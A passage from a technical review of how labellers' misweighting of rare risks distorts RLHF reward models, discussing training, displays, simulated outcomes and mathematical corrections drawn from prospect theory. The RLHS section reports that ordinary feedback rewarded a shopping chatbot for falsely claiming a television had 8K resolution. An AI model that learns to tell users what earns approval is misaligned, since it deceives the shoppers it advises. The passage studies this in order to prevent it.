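| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
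| From 1% to 10% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Second fall divided by first | 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 | undefined |

The bottom row is the most useful because dividing one fall in score by another cancels out both the arbitrary scale of the scores and the severity of the harm. Researchers can therefore compare a vivid description with a plain one even if the vivid one makes the reaction seem worse. A model that ignores the number would be easy to spot, but distinguishing a ratio of 2.7 from one of 2.3 would take many items, because small irregularities in the scores could hide the difference.

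Two checks would guard against misreading the results. The digits themselves might affect the score, so some versions should attach the same percentages to something harmless, such as the share of people who take the medicine in the morning. The score should hardly change across those versions. Other versions should vary the chance that the medicine works, and the score should rise with that chance.

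When a language model supplied the labels, the researchers can also have it choose between each version and a fixed safer answer. If its choices follow the odds but the reward model's scores do not, the information about the odds was lost when the developer trained the reward model. If neither responds to the odds, the labelling model is the first thing to fix.

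## Changing the labelling task: training, questions and displays

A developer could try to collect better labels instead of correcting distorted ones by calculation afterwards. Labellers might weigh risks differently if they were trained, asked a different question, or shown more information on the screen. Researchers have tested versions of all three on people, but not with rare and frightening harms.

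### Teaching labellers a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to label by the rule that the learning algorithm assumes they use. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The player loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 50 for hitting a sheep, which ends the game, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

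Suppose one path picks up a coin but leaves the van eight moves from its destination, while another collects nothing and leaves it four moves away. The first path has the higher score so far (−2 against −3), but the second has the higher possible final score (43 against 40). A labeller could reasonably judge by the score so far or by the possible final score, rules the paper calls partial return and regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the labels.

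The researchers tried three changes to the labelling task. In the first, they displayed the relevant score beside each path, which they could do only because they had invented the game and knew its scoring. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the scores and gave them 12 practice comparisons with feedback, sometimes before moving them to a new game with a spaceship. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

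| Change | People (changed / control) | Rule | Labels that fit the rule, control → changed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39 / 42 | Score so far | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Score displayed | 43 / 42 | Possible final score | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Score so far | 53.7% → 75.5% | Poor |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Possible final score | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
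| Training, then a new game | 10 / 10 | Score so far | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10 / 10 | Possible final score | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | 9 / 9 | Score so far | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | 9 / 9 | Possible final score | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

"Better" in the last column means that rewards learned from the changed labels led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test. In two rows the reward improved although the labels fitted the rule no better, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. The researchers attribute the one poor result to a shortage of comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved that result.

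The significance tests for the labels treat every answer as independent, but in most groups all the answers came from nine or ten people. If each person's 50 answers correlate with one another at 0.1, then 500 labels carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. By that rough measure, the 22-point effect of teaching the score-so-far rule is still clear, but the 10-point effect of the new question is not. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks, so a company that screened as strictly would lose many of its labellers.

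Each move in the training experiments had a known result, so nobody had to weigh probabilities, and applying the findings to risk is an inference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately left risk aversion out of their study, but they suggest that the same methods might work for rules that include it.

One further experiment did involve chance. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, so a good decision could end badly. Three groups of ten people each answered a different question. One group got the usual question, one got the question about decision-making, and one got "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither new question significantly moved labels toward its intended rule. The question about decision-making should have helped people judge the decision instead of its result, but the share of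 labels that fitted the decision-making rule fell from 65.9 to 61.2 percent. By a different measure, the question about where to start significantly shifted labels toward the decision-making rule, which was unintended. The board had only a few tunnels, so none of the outcomes was rare.

Training for risk would have to teach people to give a 10 percent chance of harm ten times the weight of a 1 percent chance of the same harm. The spaceship results suggest keeping this lesson simple, because people applied the score-so-far rule in the new game but didn't apply the harder rule, and those who had learned the harder rule found it more difficult to concentrate.

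### Whether the labels still belong to the labeller

One objection to training labellers is that they may then report what fits the algorithm instead of what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. Without training, an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule for how people choose will also misrepresent their values.

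The reply works well for the game because the researchers told participants what each outcome was worth and could therefore check the learned reward against those values. A developer who collects opinions on medical advice can't check the reward this way.

The researchers also asked the trained participants how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far and 6.3 for the rule based on the possible final score, yet both groups followed their rules in about 75 percent of labels. People can evidently learn to give labels they only half agree with, so a high rate of rule-following does not show that training preserved their preferences. The final question in the training experiment made the rules easier to follow, because it asked directly which path had the higher score under the rule.

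For risk, the objection applies only to some labellers. A labeller who has been treating a 1 percent chance like an 8 percent chance may be glad of the correction, but one who dislikes exposing strangers to any danger would be learning to hide a real preference. Developers who train labellers to weigh odds should therefore ask the same question about agreement, and let labellers depart from the rule when they disagree with it.

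### When the labeller has to guess the odds

Training people to weigh probabilities helps little when the task does not state any. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The better choice depends on how well the car will drive after training, which the labeller has to guess.

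Suppose the cliff road saves 10 minutes and two labellers both consider a fall as bad as a delay of 100,000 minutes. For them, the cliff road is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below 1 in 10,000. A labeller who imagines an expert driver will choose it, and one who imagines a learner will not. Their labels conflict although they have the same values and weigh probabilities correctly. If the car actually drives like a learner, training on the first labeller's choice will teach it to take the cliff road even though the risk is too high.

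Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated labellers assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong.

| Rate the labellers assumed | Agent never moves randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
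| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The figures are average scores after training. Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The largest drop came when labellers were needlessly cautious because they underrated an agent that made no random moves.

The paper also proves that, in a simple setting with noiseless labels, if a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − d). Here d is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. For the robot in the crowded hall, mistaking a 1 percent chance of a bump for 10 percent is an error of 90 seconds. If d is 0.99, the limit is 9,000 seconds, which is too loose to be reassuring.

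To test whether beliefs affect real labels, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third group no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously, always legally. Of 259 people, 146 passed the checks. The researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only the answers those people were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving did (p = .015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

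A crash video may frighten people as well as lower their opinion of the car. Participants' written comments confirm the lower opinion, but nobody asked them to estimate the chance of an accident, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of belief from that of fear. Belief seems a more likely explanation than fear, because imagining a stock market crash did not reliably change risk-taking in the larger priming experiments described earlier.

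Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits, or showing them recordings of its recent behaviour between rounds of labelling. The second method works only for failures common enough to appear in the recordings.

### Showing outcomes instead of odds

Developers could also show labellers the consequences of an answer, so that they don't have to predict them. *RLHS* tests this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A shopper who wants 8K resolution may rate the chatbot highly for claiming that a television has it, and find out only later that it doesn't. Ordinary feedback, given before the shopper finds out, rewards the false claim. *RLHS* instead has a language model simulate the purchase and its result before the judge gives feedback.

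In the main experiments, the same language model also acted as the judge. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots:

| | Ordinary feedback | Feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

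Shoppers liked both chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. The simulation of outcomes does not have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's answer cannot influence it. In a related test, when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the benefit to simulated shoppers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

This should help against answers that play down a danger, but one simulated outcome gives very little information about a 1 percent risk. One outcome was usually enough for the judge to see what mattered about a television, because it either has 8K resolution or lacks it.

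Suppose crossing the hall saves the robot 30 seconds, β is 0.05 per second as before, and a bump is now as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay. With a 1 percent chance of a bump, the expected harm is 100 seconds, so only 3 percent of labellers who weighed the risk correctly would choose the hall. If each labeller instead sees one simulated crossing, 99 percent of them see no bump. About 82 percent of those choose the hall, so the hall's overall share is 81 percent. Making the bump a hundred times worse would not lower that share, because the labellers who see no bump never learn how bad it would have been.

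Showing more outcomes helps slowly. A set of 50 recordings contains no bump 61 percent of the time, so if every labeller sees a new set, at least 49 percent of labels will still favour the hall. The labellers who do see a bump see it in at least 2 percent of their recordings, twice the true rate. The number of recordings needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once is about 3 divided by its probability:

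| Chance of the harm | Chance that 50 recordings miss it | Recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | about 30 |
| 1% | 61% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | about 30,000 |

Psychologists have studied the same contrast in choices about money. People who read the odds tend to act as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn by trying the options tend to act as if they were less likely. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reviewed this difference, called the description-experience gap, using data from 28 publications. With vaccination, for example, parents read that a side effect is possible, while doctors have given the vaccine many times without seeing it.

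Researchers disagree about the cause. Small samples often miss rare events, as in the hall, and people may also give more weight to what they saw last. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, add that the two groups have different information, because people who see 50 trials can only estimate the probability that the others are told. Someone who has seen no bump in 50 crossings cannot be sure whether the chance is zero or 1 percent.

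A developer could remove the sampling error by choosing 100 recordings, exactly one of which shows a bump, and telling labellers that the set is representative. Watching 100 two-second recordings would take more than three minutes, while the contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds for a whole comparison. Even after watching them all, labellers might overlook the one bump or focus on it too much.

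### Asking about severity and leaving the odds to a machine

Labellers can be too cautious when they read the odds and too bold when they watch outcomes. A developer could avoid both problems by asking them only how bad each outcome would be if it were certain. For the original bump, they might say it is as bad as a 1,000-second delay. A simulator could then run the crossing 10,000 times. If it counted 100 bumps, a program would penalise the crossing by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 seconds. The result would contain no probability weighting because no person would have weighed a probability.

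Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting labels about both results and decisions, because the two sets together carry more information than either alone. Labels about results can teach an algorithm that winning a lottery is better than losing, and labels about decisions can teach it that buying a ticket is a mistake.

The drug studies come closest to a test of separate questions. Labels computed by multiplying participants' own prices by the probabilities would have differed from their choices about half the time, though the researchers had picked the problems to provoke disagreement. The method would clearly change labels about rare harms. Whether it would improve them depends on how well people can state severity. They may do this badly for the gravest harms, which the students may have underpriced.

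Still, the answers need not be very accurate to be an improvement. On the curves used earlier, ordinary labels make a harm with a 1 percent chance look 4 to 8 times as bad as it is, and one with a 0.1 percent chance 8 to 39 times. If the odds are right, misjudging severity by less than a factor of four causes a smaller distortion than that. The method is therefore most attractive for the rarest harms, provided somebody knows how rare they are.

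The odds can come from clinical trials for a drug, or from a good simulator for a robot. Asking labellers to estimate them would bring back the guesses that made the cliff example go wrong, and multiplying by a wrong estimate carries the full error into the result. A labeller who guessed 0.1 percent when the true chance was 1 percent would make the charge ten times too small. In an ordinary label, the same person's overweighting of small chances would have hidden that mistake.

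Multiplying also removes any deliberate preference for caution. Developers could keep some ordinary comparisons as a check. They would need these comparisons anyway for qualities such as clarity, which don't depend on odds.

### Putting the arithmetic on the screen

A less drastic option is to keep the ordinary comparison and display more numbers beside it. The choice of numbers seems to matter. When Suter and colleagues showed students their own prices next to the side effects, the students' sensitivity to probability did not change. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each path's score, labels moved toward the score by 20 points or more, although nobody told participants to use it. The students still had to multiply a price by a probability, whereas each path's score was already a total. The tasks differ in many other ways, but displaying the expected harm looks more promising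 than displaying the numbers needed to calculate it.

For the joint-pain answer, the screen might show the risk of bleeding as equivalent to 10 extra hours of recovery, a figure calculated from what the labeller had said about severity. The labeller could accept the figure or overrule it. If nearly everyone copied it, the labels would add nothing to the machine's calculation.

Clearer pictures of the odds may help people who misread number formats. For example, a grid of 1,000 small figures with one coloured in makes the denominator of "1 in 1,000" visible. But most of the people who appeared to neglect probabilities in the drug studies had probably read them, so a better picture may not change their choices. Hiring labellers who are good with numbers might not solve the problem either, as the bet with the five-cent loss showed.

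The experiment proposed earlier for working labellers could also test a display at modest cost. One group would see only the chance of the harm, and another would also see the expected harm in hours of recovery. For a 0.1 percent chance of a harm as bad as 1,000 hours, the switching point would be 1 hour under correct weighing and 39 hours under the standard curve. If the display moved the switching point toward 1 hour, the researchers could ask those labellers whether they agreed with the displayed figure or just followed it.

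## Correcting distorted labels by calculation

Changing the labelling task can't correct labels that a developer has already collected, but the developer could estimate how far labellers misweighed the risks and adjust the labels or the training formula to compensate. The adjustment improves the reward model only if the labellers made a mistake, and scholars disagree about when a strong reaction to a small danger is a mistake.

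### Whether to correct at all

Decision analysts, who help people with hard choices such as whether to have an operation, met this problem long before RLHF. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) point out that analysts traditionally use expected utility both to work out the best decision and to interpret a client's answers about gambles. A client may want to decide by expected utility but give answers that violate it, so the analyst will misread what the client values. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose calculating a correction when the analyst cannot resolve these biases with the client in person. Developers who buy labels in bulk usually cannot resolve them in person with labelers either.

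The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term probability neglect, argues that some fears are plainly mistaken. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying because they wanted to stay safe. Driving is more dangerous per mile, so their choice was a mistake by their own standard. Sunstein wants governments to set priorities by the size of a risk rather than by public alarm. But he counts fear as a harm in itself, and thinks governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. By the same reasoning, a patient who would lie awake over a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stroke has some reason to choose another drug, and a correction based only on the odds would leave that reason out.

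In *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan and colleagues argued against him that people's fears of things like guns and nuclear power follow their cultural values and express a view of how society should be run. In their view, an official who treats such a fear as a miscalculation overrides those values. Sunstein replied that cultural values often influence beliefs about risk through the same mental shortcuts that produce other errors, so their influence doesn't make the beliefs sound. For preference labels, Kahan's objection seems strongest when an answer concerns a publicly disputed danger. It has less force when an answer compares two drugs that differ only in their side effects.

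The philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution on other grounds in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread, as well as about their average. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 1 percent chance of harm gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. A person with this second r who considers a bump as bad as a delay of 1,000 seconds would send the robot across the hall only if it saved at least 20 seconds, instead of the 10 seconds implied by expected utility. On Buchak's account that is not a mistake, so a developer who corrected the figure to 10 would replace the person's attitude to risk with a different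 one.

Buchak's formula could also help developers recognise consistent caution. With r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of harm gets a weight of 75 percent, and the person is more cautious than expected utility theory recommends at every probability. A labeller who follows Prelec's curve treats a 1 percent chance of harm as 7.9 percent but a 50 percent chance as only 45 percent. Buchak's theory technically allows that pattern, but a general dislike of risk cannot explain it, because the labeller gives the 50 percent chance too little weight. Developers could therefore compare labels at several probabilities to check whether a correction would remove a distortion or a consistent attitude to risk.

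People sometimes stand by choices that violate expected utility. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people read arguments for and against the independence condition, and most of those who had violated it kept to their choices. A framing effect is easier to call an error, because someone who prefers the strong medicine under one wording and the mild medicine under another can hardly defend both choices after learning that the facts were the same.

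Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose letting a language model decide which labels to trust. They acknowledge that this risks paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That reply works for arithmetical fallacies but does not fully answer the objection for dreaded risks, because experiments can show that people depart from expected utility but cannot show that they are wrong to do so.

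### A correction from health economics

Bleichrodt and colleagues developed their correction for questions about health. Suppose a patient with chronic pain could have an operation that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient. An analyst varies p until the patient has no preference between the operation and living with the pain. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected utility implies that life with the pain has a utility of p. A patient who has no preference at p = 0.90 would therefore consider the pain a tenth as bad as death.

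Prospect theory interprets the answer differently. If the patient takes life with the pain as the reference point, full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u, where u is the utility of life with the pain. The two options are then equally good when:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Solving for u gives the correction:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

The number λ measures loss aversion. The formula has two weighting curves, w⁺ and w⁻, because the theory of Tversky and Kahneman (1992) lets people weight gains and losses differently. With their usual parameters (0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses and a λ of 2.25), w⁺(0.90) is 0.712 and w⁻(0.10) is 0.170. The patient's 0.90 becomes:

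u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65

After correction, the pain is 35 percent as bad as death instead of 10 percent. The patient gave too much weight to a small chance of death and so refused riskier operations, which the standard method wrongly treated as evidence that the pain was mild. A doctor who relied on the uncorrected figure would advise against an operation with a 20 percent death rate, although the operation is worth the risk under the corrected figure.

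Loss aversion accounts for part of the correction, and it may not apply to everyone. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, studied students who faced real gains and losses of money. When a payment included a loss, most of them behaved as if they judged the net payment rather than the loss itself. A patient who likewise ignored the reference point would weigh both outcomes of the operation on a single curve, and the corrected utility would be w⁺(p).

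| Probability the patient states | Corrected utility with a reference point | Corrected utility without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction in an experiment that measured utilities in three ways. The first was the method just described. In the second, participants gave the sure outcome they considered as good as a given gamble. The third was the tradeoff method, explained below. Without the correction, the first two methods gave different utilities, although under expected utility they should match. The correction removed the difference, which is encouraging, but both methods could still be wrong in the same way.

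A developer could apply the same idea to preference labels by adding back what overweighting took away. In the earlier example, crossing the hall saved 30 seconds at a 1 percent risk of a bump, and only 8 percent of labellers chose it. Those labels give the hall a score of about −2.45 relative to the longer route. The correction is:

β × h × (w(p) − p) = 0.05 × 1,000 × (0.079 − 0.01) = 3.45

Adding the correction raises the score to +1.0, which matches the 73 percent who would choose the hall if they weighed the risk correctly. Such a correction can reverse a ranking that nearly all labellers agree on. To calculate the correction, the developer must know the chance of the harm, how bad labellers consider it and which weighting curve they follow.

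The correction can help even if the developer picks the wrong curve. A labeller who follows Prelec's curve wants 39 seconds in return for a 0.1 percent risk. If the developer corrects this with Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the estimated harm is about 4,600 seconds. The true harm is 1,000 seconds, and the uncorrected estimate is 39,000.

### Questions in which the weight cancels

A developer can avoid choosing a curve by asking questions whose answers do not depend on it. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), call their version the tradeoff method. They asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose between two operations. Survival depended on both the disease and the operation:

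| | With disease 1 | With disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Participants gave the value of Y that made the operations equally attractive. The average answer was 11.3 years. The researchers then replaced the 6 years with each person's own answer and asked again, and the average rose to 17.0 years. Two more rounds gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years.

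If s is the weight a person gives to disease 2, the first two answers imply:

s × (u(11.3) − u(6)) = (1 − s) × (u(5) − u(2))

s × (u(17.0) − u(11.3)) = (1 − s) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and s cancels. Going from 6 to 11.3 years is therefore worth as much to this average person as going from 11.3 to 17.0. This holds whatever s is, even if the person has only a vague idea of the odds. Wakker and Deneffe told participants only that their chance of disease 1 was below the 66 percent found among older patients. Under cumulative prospect theory, the weight cancels as long as the event stays the same, the better outcome stays on the same side, and the outcomes are all gains or all losses.

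The same participants also answered questions of the kind that Bleichrodt and colleagues later corrected, so we can check how well a standard correction works. Wakker and Deneffe ran a second experiment about investments. The table shows the results of applying the correction with a reference point to the average probabilities that people stated in each experiment.

| Utility from the tradeoff method | Life years: stated | Life years: corrected | Money: stated | Money: corrected |
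|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

For life years, the correction brings the first two figures much closer to the tradeoff method's and leaves the third about as far off as before, but in the other direction. For money, it makes the second and third figures considerably worse. This check is rough because it corrects averages instead of individual answers, and because only 20 people stated probabilities for life years and 35 for money. Still, one set of parameters clearly does not suit both tasks.

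Wakker and Deneffe found similarly curved utilities for life years and money, but larger departures from expected utility for life years. This fits the drug studies, in which people responded less to the probability of a side effect than to the probability of losing money. However, the two groups were different people, and all the outcomes were imaginary.

A simpler version would suit preference labels. Suppose two answers recommend treatments that each have a 1 percent chance of a complication. One complication is a temporary loss of sight, and the other is extra hours of recovery. If labellers split evenly when the recovery takes 1,000 extra hours, they consider the loss of sight as bad as those 1,000 hours, because the same weight multiplies both. Even labellers who ignore probability would give the right answer, since only the outcomes differ. The developer could then multiply 1,000 hours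 by the true chance of the complication. Unlike the severity questions in the previous section, this version doesn't require anyone to imagine that a grave harm is certain.

The method fails if Rottenstreich and Hsee were right that fear changes the probability weight. If γ is 0.5 for the loss of sight and 0.61 for extra recovery time, labellers would split evenly at about 1,480 hours instead of 1,000 when the chance is 1 percent, and at about 970 when it is 50 percent. A developer can check for this by asking at both probabilities, since the answer should not change if the two outcomes have the same weighting curve.

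The method also has practical limits. Few existing labels compare two answers with equal odds, so the developer would need to collect new ones. Labelers may feel that no amount of recovery time is as bad as a stroke. In the life-years experiment, four people were left out of the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question, and another nine had given inconsistent or incomplete answers. Errors also accumulate when each question builds on the last answer. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the ninth value has three times the error of the first.

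The tradeoff method also measures gains and losses separately. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, explain that measuring utility across both is harder because people may weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently. A developer would face this difficulty if labellers saw the time saved by crossing the hall as a gain and a bump as a loss.

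### Trusting some labels less

Horter and colleagues leave the labels as they are and change how much each one influences the reward model. They estimate the probability D that bias influenced a particular choice, and use it to set the rationality parameter for that label:

β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

The larger experiment used a k of 30 and a θ of 0.40, so β is almost 1 for a label with a D of 0.20, 0.5 for a D of 0.40, and 0.0025 for a D of 0.60.

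They tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases. The smaller set has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the larger one has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with a biased one. They generated the preference labels rather than collecting them from people, and most of the labels favoured the biased answer. A language model estimated D. They then trained reward models on the labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to score well on those reward models.

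Before this training, the Mistral model gave the less biased answer to 42.4 percent of the questions in the larger set. The results afterwards depended on the mix of labels:

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Less biased answers, β fixed at 1 | Less biased answers, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at a lower value did not help, because it never changes which answer the majority favours. A single rationality parameter could not explain the cautious drivers for the same reason. The improvement also depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. For the 21 biases that it identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of less biased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β, but for four biases on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the share rose by at most one point.

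The gains appear to be specific to bias, since the adjusted model did about as well as the untrained one on a separate truthfulness test. Training on the smaller set also slightly improved answers about anchoring bias in the larger set, from 37.7 to 44.3 percent.

The method relies on unbiased labels, and all the fixed mixtures included at least one for every question. With three biased labels for each unbiased one, the reward model ranks the unbiased answer first only if the biased labels' β is less than a third of the unbiased labels' β. If every label on a question favours the biased answer, no positive β can reverse the ranking. Setting β to zero removes those labels from training, so the reward model can rank the answers only by generalising from other questions.

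Horter and colleagues showed this dependence in an additional experiment on the smaller set. When they set β according to whether the question tended to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the label favoured, 9.4 percent of answers were correct, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9 percent). When β depended on the chosen answer instead, 54.6 percent were correct.

The hall example has some dissenting labels, because 8 percent of labellers chose to cross. Suppose the judge fully trusts those labels and gives the other 92 percent the same bias score. With Horter and colleagues' settings, the best-fitting score of the hall relative to the longer route would be:

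| Bias score D for labels against the hall | β for those labels | Score of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.998 | −2.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | −1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.047 | +0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.0025 | +4.2 |

The correct score is +1.0. The method gets close to it when D is 0.50, but a slightly lower D leaves the ranking wrong, and a slightly higher D makes the robot far too inclined to cross. The formula doesn't include the size or probability of the harm, so it can produce the correct score only by chance.

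If the judge instead lowered β to 0.5 for every label about the hall, the fitted score would fall to −4.9. A lower β assumes that the labellers are less reliable, so only a very large difference in value would explain why 92 percent of them agreed. In practice, a lower β also reduces each label's effect during training, so a short training run might not reach −4.9.

Risky choices would also be harder for a judge to assess than the questions in these experiments, which each had an answer that researchers could identify as correct or least biased. A choice between two drugs often has no such answer, because it depends on how much the labeller dreads each side effect. The judge may be biased too, since many language models change their recommendations when the same risk is described differently. Horter and colleagues added random noise to their judge's scores and calculated that the adjusted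 β values would still do more good than harm on average, but this calculation doesn't cover a framing effect that the judge shares with the labellers, because such errors aren't random.

### A training method that imitates prospect theory

Prospect theory had already entered language model training in 2024, when Ethayarajh and colleagues published *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation. KTO needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison, and trains the language model without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward, r, as the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The value of r then depends on a reference point z, the average reward of the model's own answers:

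value of a good answer = λ_good × sigmoid(c × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_bad × sigmoid(c × (z − r))

Training maximizes these values by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. As in prospect theory, the curve flattens away from the reference point, and c controls how quickly. Setting λ_bad higher than λ_good represents loss aversion, but developers can also set the two equal or use them to balance unequal numbers of good and bad marks. The formula has no probability weighting. In the original experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that need comparisons, so it has practical advantages regardless of how well it models human psychology.

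KTO does not correct the distortions that prospect theory describes. If frightened labellers mark an answer as bad because it mentions a 1 percent chance of a stroke, KTO treats that mark like any other bad mark and makes the model less likely to give that answer. Setting λ_bad higher could count loss aversion twice, because the marks of loss-averse labellers already reflect it.

Later work has continued to imitate human perception. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) does include distorted probabilities. It argues that clipping, a common way to keep reinforcement learning stable, already resembles how people misperceive probability, and it deliberately builds that resemblance into several training methods. These probabilities are the chances that the model will produce particular text, not the chances of the harm that the text describes, so this method would not correct a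 label that overweights the risk of a stroke either.

### Curves that move with the gambles

Any correction that uses a fitted weighting curve assumes that the curve describes the labellers and not just the questions they answered. Stewart, Reimers and Harris challenged this assumption in 2015. In one experiment, a first group chose among gambles with mostly small chances of winning (1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 99 percent), and a second group chose among gambles with mostly large chances (1, 50, 90, 95, 98 and 99 percent). The curve fitted to the first group's choices gave a 50 percent chance more weight than the curve fitted to the second group's. Utility curves for money shifted in a similar way when the researchers changed the prizes.

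Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, in *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, reanalysed the five original experiments and ran 14 new ones, with 1,880 participants in total. The shift replicated. Across all 19 experiments, the fitted value of a typical prize or probability differed between the two sets of gambles by 0.17 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.22), on a scale where the largest prize or probability has a value of 1. Most of the evidence concerns prizes, because only two of the new experiments varied the probabilities, with 29 and 49 people.

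Stewart and colleagues explained the shift with a theory that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. A prize of £200 would seem better when most of the other prizes are smaller. Alempaki and colleagues tested this by mixing both sets of gambles for the same people. When the researchers separated the choices by set for analysis, the fitted curves still differed, by 0.13. Ranking within each set could not have caused this difference, because people didn't know there were two sets.

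The researchers also compared different groups' answers to the same 20 questions, without fitting a curve. The ranking theory predicts that people who mostly saw small prizes would choose the safer gamble more often, but they chose it slightly less often (odds ratio 0.90).

Alempaki and colleagues simulated the choices of 200 agents who all had the same fixed utility function and made random errors. When the errors were the same size on every question, the fitting procedure recovered roughly the right function from either set of gambles. When the errors grew with the difference between the prizes, the procedure produced a shift like the one in the experiments, although the agents' preferences had not changed. The researchers conclude that the shift may instead come from fitting an incorrect model of choice, and add that the right model may be hard to find.

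The Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models makes the same kind of assumption about errors. If labellers make more errors when an answer involves a grave harm, a curve fitted to their labels could look distorted even if they weighed the odds correctly. A developer who corrected for this apparent distortion would then introduce a bias.

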